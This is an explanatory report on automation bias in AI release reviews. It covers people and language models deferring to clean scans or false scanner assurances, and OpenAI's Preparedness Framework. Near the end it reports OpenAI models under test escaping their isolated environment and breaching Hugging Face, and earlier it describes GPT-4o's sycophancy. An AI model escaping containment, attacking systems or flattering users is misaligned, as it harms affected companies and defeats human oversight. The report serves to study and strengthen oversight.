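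A developer can only plant the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of, and may make them simpler or more obvious than real ones, which would make the scanner look better than it is. The test also can't show how many real flaws the refund agent has, so the reviewer still needs another source for the 30%. The measured rate applies only to that version of the scanner and its rules, so the shop would have to repeat the test after a major update to either.

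## Why human reviewers defer to scan results

Suppose the refund agent's reviewer has calculated that a clean code scan still leaves a 15% chance of a serious flaw. With the launch due the next day and four green ticks on the release page, the reviewer may still sign off as if the chance were zero.

No survey, audit or experiment appears to have measured how often the people who approve AI releases treat a clean scan as a full assessment. The closest evidence comes from a university class, two studies of practitioners and one release that went wrong.

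### Evidence from people who approve AI systems

In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) describe a class in which cybersecurity students decided whether to approve three agent skills. Each skill had a harmless script and risky written instructions. In one, the script only suggested routine maintenance steps, but the instructions told the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved. When students found nothing wrong in a script, they tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe.

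The refund agent's reviewer would make a similar mistake if they treated a clean model file as evidence about how the agent handles refunds. In the class, though, the false reassurance came from the students' own reading of the code, and the scanner they used afterwards flagged all three skills. The instructors observed this tendency but didn't count how many students showed it, and only 11 of the 22 students answered the surveys. Before the class, seven of the 11 said they would rely on other people's judgement when approving a tool, for example by checking whether others had reviewed it or whether it complied with a policy. Only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions.

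Working developers also approve actions they haven't examined closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which can ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative, and approving one command is a much smaller decision than approving a release.

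In *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), security practitioners say they routinely check AI findings against official documentation and reproduce attacks before acting on a fix. Some also build AI scanners into release gates. The checks they describe apply to problems a scanner reports, not to scans that report none.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the automated evaluations generally looked good before launch, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used for the release decision tracked sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it launched because of the positive signals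 from users.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that OpenAI had followed automated evaluations and user trials over its testers' impressions. That seems fair, but the case is only partly about deference to automation, because the user trials also reflected human opinions. The testers were also more concerned about tone and style, and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem.

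### Experiments on similar tasks

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find what an automated review has missed, whereas most experiments on automation bias test whether people accept a wrong suggestion. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. They wrote a third of the reviews without automated help, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared but presented as automated.

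| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

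GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with 50%, so they added little. Developers without help also found 50%. If the developers with GPT-4's reviews had also found half of the problems it missed, they would have reached about 71%, assuming those problems were no harder to find than the others. Instead, they mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had commented on. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were minor.

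The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues warn that the experiment may have been too small to give reliable results. GPT-4 is also an old model. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment as a warning against trusting automated reviews too much, but also show that the tools have improved a lot. The best review agent they tested caught 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects within its top five comments. A developer who checked only the code flagged in those comments would still miss more than a quarter of the bugs. Performance also dropped sharply on one company's private code.

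A much larger experiment, with 2,784 participants, tested whether people correct wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each participant ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions. Participants believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had written them. About half had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the experiment as showing that participants were less likely to correct errors when this took extra effort, but the original results are less clear-cut.

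People who had to enter a figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work therefore made people less willing to object, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. In a release review, accepting a clean report takes one click, while objecting can mean reproducing a flaw, writing it up and delaying the launch.

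Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI's suggestion misspelt a number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. The missing check on who owns an order is more like the second kind, because nothing on the page looks wrong. However, every participant saw suggestions, so the 31% may reflect how hard those errors were to catch rather than deference to the AI.

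Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though a larger sum might have. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, and a reviewer who has seen a hundred clean reports with no harm afterwards might react differently.

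Other studies find little or no automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The count is unreliable, since their list of nine includes one study twice and their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. The participants and tasks in these studies matter more than the count. Five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

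This is reassuring for a reviewer who knows payment systems and will have to deal with any wrong refunds, but less so for a manager who approves a dozen unfamiliar systems a month, because an expert in one field may be a novice in another. The comparison also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of motivation, because the experts usually had both.

Training might also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Military Academy cadets with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched to a wrong answer after seeing AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. However, cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and they were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

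### Pressures inside an organisation

Deadlines may make reviewers more likely to defer to scan results, but the experimental evidence is not clear-cut. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a test in which pathology experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure left this rate about the same, though the errors seemed to get larger. Both findings are tentative because the analysis relies on descriptive statistics. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide.

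A deadline can also limit the reviewer's evidence before the review begins. If the shop drops the trial with real customers to launch on Friday, the reviewer will have only the scans to rely on. An experiment that gives everyone the same evidence can't measure this effect.

Volume has better support as a cause, though much of that support is opinion. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code their agents wrote. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people relied more on AI when a task involved more variables, apparently to reduce mental effort. The refund agent changes most weeks, so its reviewer could receive about 200 scan reports a year. Reading each one as carefully as the first would take up much of the reviewer's working time.

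A green or red status omits details that might prompt a question. No study seems to have tested this by giving some release reviewers a green tick and others the full report. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* by Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) offers indirect evidence, citing a study in which people followed cautiously worded advice less than confident advice of equal accuracy. A green tick cannot express caution, whereas "No findings in 412 files, one file unreadable" would probably make more reviewers stop and ask which file.

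Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that it matters whether reviewers look at specific changes. Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of agent action without close review. General care in reviewing code had no such association. The associations with inspecting diffs were modest and don't prove that it makes people check more, but a diff gives a reviewer something specific to examine.

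Compliance rules can make matters worse if they require only that somebody run a scan. A team then gets the same credit for a report it never opened as for one it studied. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026) examines compliance software that copies one answer into several sets of requirements. If an employee answers "yes" to "Has a security scan been completed?", that answer could satisfy three sets of requirements without anyone asking what the scan covered. The paper also cites research on the limited effort that employees will put into following security rules. Staff might plausibly put that effort into whatever the form requires, but nobody appears to have compared approvals under rules that require only a scan with approvals under rules that also require someone to review the results.

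Responsibility can also be so divided that nobody checks the whole system. At the shop, the developers might expect the reviewer to catch mistakes, the reviewer might assume the security team chose suitable scanners, and the security team might assume the developers know who should see which orders. Separating these duties helps only if each person knows what the others have checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which suggests that making one person answerable for the decision could help.

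But people who feel watched may also reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with reason to worry about how they looked followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. The recommendations were right 85% of the time, while the answers participants chose instead were right about 25% of the time. A reviewer who wants to look independent could overrule a sound scan finding.

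Warning people about the risks may not be enough. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and another difference between the groups may explain the gap. Still, for six of the seven kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review.

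### How false alarms lead people to ignore real flaws

Reviewers may instead ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Fujiyama and Shamim cite reports from security analysts that most of the findings they receive are false and that checking them takes up most of their work. They also cite studies showing that developers abandon code scanners with high false-positive rates.

In the RealVuln benchmark, about one in five of Semgrep's findings matched a real flaw. If a developer needs 15 minutes to check each finding, it takes about 75 minutes to find a real flaw, including an hour spent on false positives. Some of the real flaws will also be trivial, so a developer with other work might reasonably stop reading the list before reaching a serious one.

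People sometimes act on a noisy tool's output rather than ignore it. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, although they complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. The comments also delayed the work, raising the average time to complete a change.

False alarms can also lead a reviewer to rely too much on a scanner that developers have started to ignore. Suppose the shop's developers get tired of the false alarms and dismiss 40 findings in bulk, including two real flaws. The next report is clean, and the reviewer, who never saw the 40 findings, trusts it and approves the system with both flaws still in it.

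The reviewer can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of dismissed findings. A sample of 10 would have a 44% chance of including at least one of the two real flaws, and a sample of 20 would have a 76% chance. Checking 20 findings at 15 minutes each would take five hours, which may be too long for every weekly change but is reasonable before a first launch.

Making a tool report less is also only a partial solution. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding a tool's uncertain predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. A security scanner that left out uncertain findings would produce more clean reports, which reviewers might take as a sign of safety. Listing uncertain findings separately would be better, because developers could deal with the clear findings first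 and reviewers could still see the rest.

### Deciding before seeing the result

The reviewer could also form a view of the system before opening the scan reports. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code review, with the automated review as a further check after the manual one. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. In other studies they cite, people who formed a view first used the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions.

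Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an automated answer. *The Amplifier Effect* cites experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such steps reduced over-reliance on AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much they would improve a release review.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice doesn't eliminate deference. The pathologists, the cadets and the members of the public all did this, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, at rates of roughly 4% to 9%. Those rates don't show how much worse the results would have been if they had seen the advice first.

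Wen and colleagues also made their students write down a recommendation before running the scanner. Some students then used the scanner's finding to question their first decision, while others only reported it. The researchers didn't collect the worksheets, so they couldn't compare the first and final recommendations. Ten of the 11 students who answered the survey said that the scanner added something to their own inspection. One, for example, had read a setting without realising that it would keep the agent running in the background. Reviewers who decide before running a scanner can therefore still get much of its value.

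The main drawback is the time required. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers without automated help took an average of 42 minutes to review programs that averaged about 250 lines. At that rate, a reviewer would need around 56 hours to read 20,000 lines of the refund agent's code, which hardly any company would pay for every week. Reading only the order-lookup and refund functions might take an hour. The reviewer can use the coverage map to help choose which parts to read.

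After that hour, the reviewer should write down the suspected flaws and a provisional decision before opening the four reports. Suppose the list includes "Can a customer get a refund on someone else's order?" The clean code scan is no reason to cross this out, because it didn't cover that question. A reviewer who crosses it out anyway should write down what evidence settled it. This would make it harder to drop a concern just because the release page is green.

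Writing down a decision can create its own bias, since people tend to defend a position they have already taken. A reviewer who has written "approve" might explain away a serious finding. Listing open questions probably carries less of this risk than writing only yes or no, though that is also untested.

A large software company could measure the effect on its own reviewers in a day, using a copy of its code with planted flaws. Half the reviewers would see the scan report first, and the other half would list the flaws they suspect before seeing it. The company would then compare how many planted flaws each group found that the scanner had missed, and how long the reviews took. The shop has too few reviewers to get a reliable answer this way.

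## When the reviewer is also an AI model

The refund agent's reviewer could receive about 200 scan reports a year, which is more than one person can read carefully. Suppose the shop has a language model read them first. For each finding from the code scan, the model opens the relevant file and labels the finding as a real flaw or a false positive. It then writes a short summary for the release page, such as "The scanner reported 40 findings. None needs action before launch." The reviewer reads the summary and signs off.

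The human reviewer now relies on the model, which in turn relies on the scanner. People are prone to automation bias when they rely on a model, and experiments in 2026 found something similar in models that rely on a scanner.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose making this kind of arrangement standard. Reviewers would supervise AI agents that inspect code instead of inspecting it by hand, and people would still decide when work moves from one stage to the next. They list automation bias among the problems still to solve.

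### Real flaws that the model dismisses

*QASecClaw* (2026) describes a typical filter. For each finding, the model receives the type of flaw, its location and the source code, and the system keeps only the findings that the model classifies as real. If the model crashes, times out or returns a garbled answer, the system keeps the whole batch, so a technical failure can't produce a clean report. However, the report can still come out clean if the model returns a correctly formatted answer that wrongly dismisses real flaws.

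Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested AI models as filters for code scanner warnings. They ran four scanners on 2,740 small Java test programs, about half of them vulnerable. At least one scanner flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best filter, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, cut this to 6.3%. But on the vulnerable programs, the same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%.

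If those rates applied to the shop's 40 findings, and 8 of them were real, the model would leave about eight findings, six of them real. That list would be far better to work from than the original, but the model would have dismissed the other two real flaws, and the summary would list them as false positives. In the earlier calculation, a clean report from a scanner that catches 60% of serious flaws left a 15% chance that the system had one. If a model then dismisses 22% of the serious flaws the scanner catches, that chance rises to about 19%.

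The share of real flaws that the agent dismissed also varied widely by type. The agent dismissed at most 2.4% of the real flaws in five types of injection and cross-site scripting, where it could follow a user's input through the code. It dismissed 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws, often because it treated them as matters of good practice.

Results on real software varied even more. On 50 findings from recent C and C++ projects, the same agent dismissed 21 of 22 false positives and only 1 of 28 real flaws. On a sample from real Java projects, an agent running on GPT-5 dismissed 93% of the false positives but also about two-thirds of the real flaws. An agent running on a DeepSeek model dismissed none of the real flaws but only 39% of the false positives. These samples are small, and one person labelled most of the Java findings. Still, a reviewer who knows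 only that "an AI checked the findings" can't tell which of these agents checked them. Xiong and Zhang advise using such agents to support decisions, not to suppress findings automatically.

A stricter design gives the final decision to a program-analysis tool instead of the model. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), the model reconstructs the context that a piece of code needs, and the tool determines whether the reported error can occur in that context. The researchers tested this on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. Returning the final decision to the model introduced false negatives.

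This kind of filter can't catch the refund agent's missing ownership check. The scanner never reported it, so the model has no finding to confirm.

### False assurances and false alarms

Some systems give the model both the scanner's list of possible flaws and its guarantees, for example that the code checks a value before using it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when either kind of information is wrong.

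The researchers used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. Their own analysis tool produced notes on each function, listing the risky operations, the conditions that hold whenever the program reaches them, and anything the function fails to guarantee. A model then read the function and the notes and judged the function "vulnerable" or "safe". The eleven model configurations produced 16,572 audits in total.

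The main set contained 187 of the pairs. The researchers kept each function the same and changed only the notes, in six ways.

| Notes given to the model | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All the tool's notes, all true | 374 |
| True notes on the operations that the repair affects | 189 |
| True notes on other operations | 183 |
| False assurance: a vulnerable function, with a note that the missing check exists | 83 |
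| False alarm: a repaired function, with a note that a check is missing | 97 |

A typical false assurance was that line 12 checked a number before the program used it, when line 12 only returned an error code. The model was given the code, so it could have verified this.

True notes hardly helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Showing only the notes on the relevant operations raised it by four to six points, which was also not significant.

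False assurances reduced the detection of vulnerable functions. Deepseek-chat detected 75% of them with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added later lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

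Some models seemed immune to false assurances, but accuracy can be misleading here. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will detect most flaws whatever the notes contain, and a false alarm can't push it much further. The researchers therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

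The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. If false notes only made a model more or less willing to call code vulnerable, the two brackets would be about equal and the asymmetry would be near zero. On the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points *away* from "vulnerable". The asymmetry averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models.

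The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Models typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question and quoting the check there, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to other parts of the function.

Most of the gap between false assurances and false alarms seems to come from whether the model verifies the claims. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to verify individual claims, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. False assurances may also be harder to disprove, because it's easier to find a check that exists than to establish that there isn't one, and this probably accounts for some of the gap. The model rejected every false claim about a function in 48 of 57 cases for alarms, but in only 36 of 57 for assurances.

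### When the model knows the earlier verdict

A pipeline may also tell the model only whether the code passed an earlier scan. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different descriptions of its history. In one version, they told the model that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". In a milder version, they said the code had or hadn't passed its "pre-merge security checks".

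Six of the eight models followed the earlier verdict in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for flaws in C and C++ code was 28 percentage points higher when the label was "VULNERABLE" than when it was "SAFE". It also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the harmless code, so the label hadn't made it any better at distinguishing flawed code from harmless code. GPT-5.2's detection rate was instead about 9 points lower when the label was "VULNERABLE". Averaged across models, languages and wordings, the gap in detection rate between the two labels was 23.5% of a model's normal rate.

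A "SAFE" label lowered Claude's detection of C and C++ flaws by 12 points compared with no label, while "passed" lowered it by only about 2. The labels affected detection more for flaws that require reasoning about how the program behaves (a gap of 16.8 points) than for flaws with a recognisable pattern (10.5 points). The missing ownership check presumably belongs to the first kind, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

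These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Gao, because here alarming labels changed the verdicts too. The results probably differ because a general label gives the model nothing specific to check. A note that line 12 lacks a check can direct the model to line 12, whereas "VULNERABLE" might refer to anything in the function. Shahriar and colleagues found that models that changed their verdict to "vulnerable" often described a plausible flaw that wasn't there.

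It would be safer to leave "code scan: passed" out of the model's instructions, even though the shop's pipeline could easily copy it from the release page. The model can't verify what the status implies about the code, and seeing it may make the model less likely to report a flaw.

### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Instructions in the main prompt were the easiest remedy to apply. One of these, which reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, raised deepseek-chat's detection by 18 points when the assurances were false, but most of that gain disappeared on a fresh set of functions.

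Other changes did no better. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note gave an 11-point gain that wasn't statistically significant. Printing the cited line next to the note didn't help, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't help against the false ones either, perhaps because the model still failed to detect that the check was missing. It also lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

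The most reliable remedy calls the model twice. In the first call, the model receives the function and the list of claims, and must mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the line that settles it. In the second, it audits the function as before, but the notes now include a separate list of the claims the code contradicts.

| Remedy | Where tested | Flaws detected under false assurances |
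|---|---|---|
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | Main set, deepseek-chat | 64% → 82% |
| | New functions, deepseek-chat | 38% → 45% (not significant) |
| Claims checked in a separate call | Development set, deepseek-chat | 59% → 72% |
| | New functions, deepseek-chat | 54% → 66% |
| | New functions, qwen-plus | 78% → 84% (not significant) |

The 12-point gain on new functions is the most convincing result, because the researchers set the method and hypothesis before running the test. Accuracy did not fall when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained half as much and may have detected fewer flaws when the notes were true. Deepseek-chat still missed a third of the flaws after the extra check, so it remained a weak reviewer despite the improvement.

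Deleting the refuted claims gained 6 points on the development set, less than showing them did. Having the model give a verdict before it saw any notes, much like the advice for human reviewers, gained 5 points. That approach made true notes somewhat more useful, but the researchers didn't test it on the final set of new functions.

A model that checks warnings as well as assurances can reject many warnings that are true. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check individual claims, it rejected 45% of the true concerns but only 2% of the true assurances. The shop should therefore let the separate check remove assurances but not a scanner's warnings.

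Suppose the shop's model writes that the order-lookup function checks on line 40 that the order belongs to the customer. A separate model call would have to quote line 40, which might check only that the customer is logged in. The reviewer could also open the file and read the line, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on a model.

**The models in the experiment saw much less code than a release review would cover.** Each was given one short function, at most 150 lines in the main set. In a real application, the missing check might be in another file. When Xiong and Zhang stopped their filtering agent from opening other files, its accuracy on the C and C++ findings fell from 96% to 44%. A separate check would probably need access to the whole project as well.

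The researchers also invented the false notes, and nobody knows how often commercial scanners give similar false assurances. Although there were 16,572 audits, the key comparison for each model used at most 83 functions. All the models came from four Chinese companies and most ran with reasoning switched off, so the size of the effect in the latest American models is unknown, though Claude's response to the "SAFE" label suggests they aren't immune. The paper is a preprint submitted to the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals. The researchers wrote down their prediction for the seven later models in advance, but no outside party recorded the date.

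### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has moved a much larger review process toward AI review. Its reviews of new products and features cover risks to privacy, safety and security, so they are broader than a security scan. Until recently, people did almost all of this work, according to the NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* summarises a plan reported on 31 May 2025 from internal documents. Meta aimed to have AI handle up to 90% of risk assessments, and was considering this even for risks to young people, violent content and misinformation. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what the team had to do about them before release. A former Meta executive told NPR that less scrutiny meant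 higher risks, because the company would be less likely to prevent harm.

Meta replied that it would still use human expertise for "novel and complex issues" and automate only low-risk decisions. It also said that products in the European Union would still go through a separate process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. The reviews are partly a legal obligation. Since 2012, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review the privacy effects of product updates, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

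By March 2026, Meta was presenting the change as an achievement. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes a programme "with AI at its core". The AI fills in documents, finds the requirements that apply, scans product proposals and suggests fixes for experts to review. Manual work is meant to be "the fallback — not the default", which leaves experts more time for new and high-impact cases. Protti writes that teams now identify problems faster and more accurately, but this is Meta's own assessment of its system.

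Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year, which gives it good reason to automate but also makes small error rates important. If AI decided 90% of 20,000 reviews and wrongly approved the product in 1% of those, 180 products would be wrongly approved each year. It isn't clear from Meta's statements what share AI now decides without a person.

The questionnaire is probably the weakest part of the process NPR described. An answer such as "this feature doesn't collect children's data" is an assurance from the team that wants to launch, and models in the code experiments tended not to check assurances. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with questionnaires. A wrong answer could also make a risky product look routine, so it might never reach the experts Meta reserves for difficult cases.

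### The steps that Rubrik left to people

Rubrik, a business data protection and recovery company, deliberately automated less than it could have. In June 2026 it joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing and got access to Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *A month with Anthropic’s Mythos left Rubrik rethinking remediation* (2026) reports that Rubrik found so many possible flaws in a month of scanning its own code that it rebuilt its review pipeline instead of hiring more reviewers.

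In an August post, Rubrik (2026) says its engineers and security staff built software around the model to control its tool calls and supply it with facts about the business and its likely attackers. They put this context in the software because prompts tend to change over time. The model first scanned every file, and later scans focused on patterns the early ones had found. The team wanted only the right findings to reach an engineer.

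The pipeline automatically fixes only the classes of flaw for which Rubrik considers machine repair reliable and well defined. For other flaws, it prepares a plan and background information, and a person is responsible for the fix. The company writes that a surprising amount of the engineering work went into deciding what *not* to automate, and that making automation as trustworthy as possible and automating as much as possible "pull in different directions".

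This is a sensible division of work, but Rubrik describes how it fixes flaws, not how it approves releases. SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* points out that the company also didn't disclose how many findings it started with or how many remained after filtering. A person is responsible for the difficult fixes, but if the filter wrongly dismisses a real flaw, no engineer will receive a plan for it. Publishing the results of spot checks on dismissed findings would help other companies decide whether to copy the design.

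## How frontier laboratories use automated results in release decisions

The laboratory that trained the refund agent's model made its own release decision before the shop downloaded the file. Laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, base such decisions partly on automated evaluations. These work much like the shop's behavioural scan, but many test for dangerous skills, so a low score is equivalent to the shop's clean report. The laboratory has to decide how much a low score proves.

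### From a test score to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI defines two levels of capability in each area. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to create a known biological threat. A model at the Critical level could bring a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. It requires them during development too if the model is Critical.

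Testing directly whether a novice could build a weapon would be slow and dangerous, so OpenAI starts with what it calls scalable evaluations, automated tests of related skills that are easier to measure. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached one of the two levels.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | Decides whether the framework covers the release |
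| Scalable evaluations | OpenAI staff | Run the automated tests and compare scores with the indicative thresholds |
| Capabilities Report | OpenAI staff | Compile the scores and anything that affects how to read them |
| Capability decision | Safety Advisory Group | Finds that the model has crossed a level, finds that it hasn't, or asks for a deep dive |
| Safeguards Report | OpenAI staff, if the model has crossed a level | Set out the protections, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk |
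| Release | The chief executive or a delegate | Accepts the residual risk and decides |

A deep dive gathers further evidence on whether the automated results are right. It can include attacks by human experts, outside evaluators, or laboratory studies in which people attempt real biological work. These take much longer than automated tests, and the framework doesn't require a deep dive for every model.

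OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, gives advice, but the chief executive can reject it or decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### What a score below the threshold shows

If every automated score is below its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below both levels and "recommend no further action". A model can therefore pass the capability review without any expert testing it by hand.

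The group can go further, since OpenAI calls for a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were. To make the tests demanding, OpenAI runs them with its most powerful settings and best supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. The shop's first behavioural scan was far weaker because it tested the model without its tools.

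Even so, OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a hacking evaluation has 100 tasks and an indicative threshold of 60, and a new model solves 48. Five months later, the same model solves 63 with better software for planning long attacks. The first result was accurate, but it showed only that the model could solve at least 48 tasks, so it didn't rule out the model reaching the threshold.

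This makes "no further action" hard to justify from the scores alone. OpenAI says it allows for the uncertainty and reassesses its evaluations as methods improve. But the framework sets no minimum gap between a score and its threshold, so the group has to judge whether 48 is far enough below 60.

A laboratory can find out how often its automated tests miss a dangerous model only if it also gives deep dives to some models with low scores. Suppose it tests 40 models over several years, four of which have crossed a dangerous level, and the tests flag three of the four. If only flagged models get a deep dive, the experts will confirm all three, nobody will look closely at the fourth, and the tests will appear to have a perfect record. OpenAI promises periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, but lets the group decide when to ask for one.

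OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high recall, also called sensitivity. The shop can measure recall by planting 20 flaws in a copy of its code, but measuring it is harder for a laboratory, which would need several models already known to have crossed the capability level being tested. For the Critical level, there are hardly any such models.

The scope rules leave a smaller gap. The framework covers an incremental update to an existing model if its capability has increased unexpectedly and significantly, so somebody has to notice the increase before the tests that would measure it become compulsory. Smaller or compressed copies of a model that was below the High level ordinarily need no extra safety measures, which is reasonable for most copies and saves testing time for new models.

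### Whether the 2025 framework still applies

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. The reviewer thought the framework wasn't much of a commitment without one.

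OpenAI then had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. That update became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes two outside critics, from the advocacy group Encode AI and the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought the incident seemed to meet the Critical definition for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the attack had continued independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

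These critics were outsiders interpreting the framework without OpenAI's test results. But their argument is consistent with the framework's call for judgement based on all the evidence, because a real break-in is evidence about a model's hacking ability regardless of its earlier test scores.

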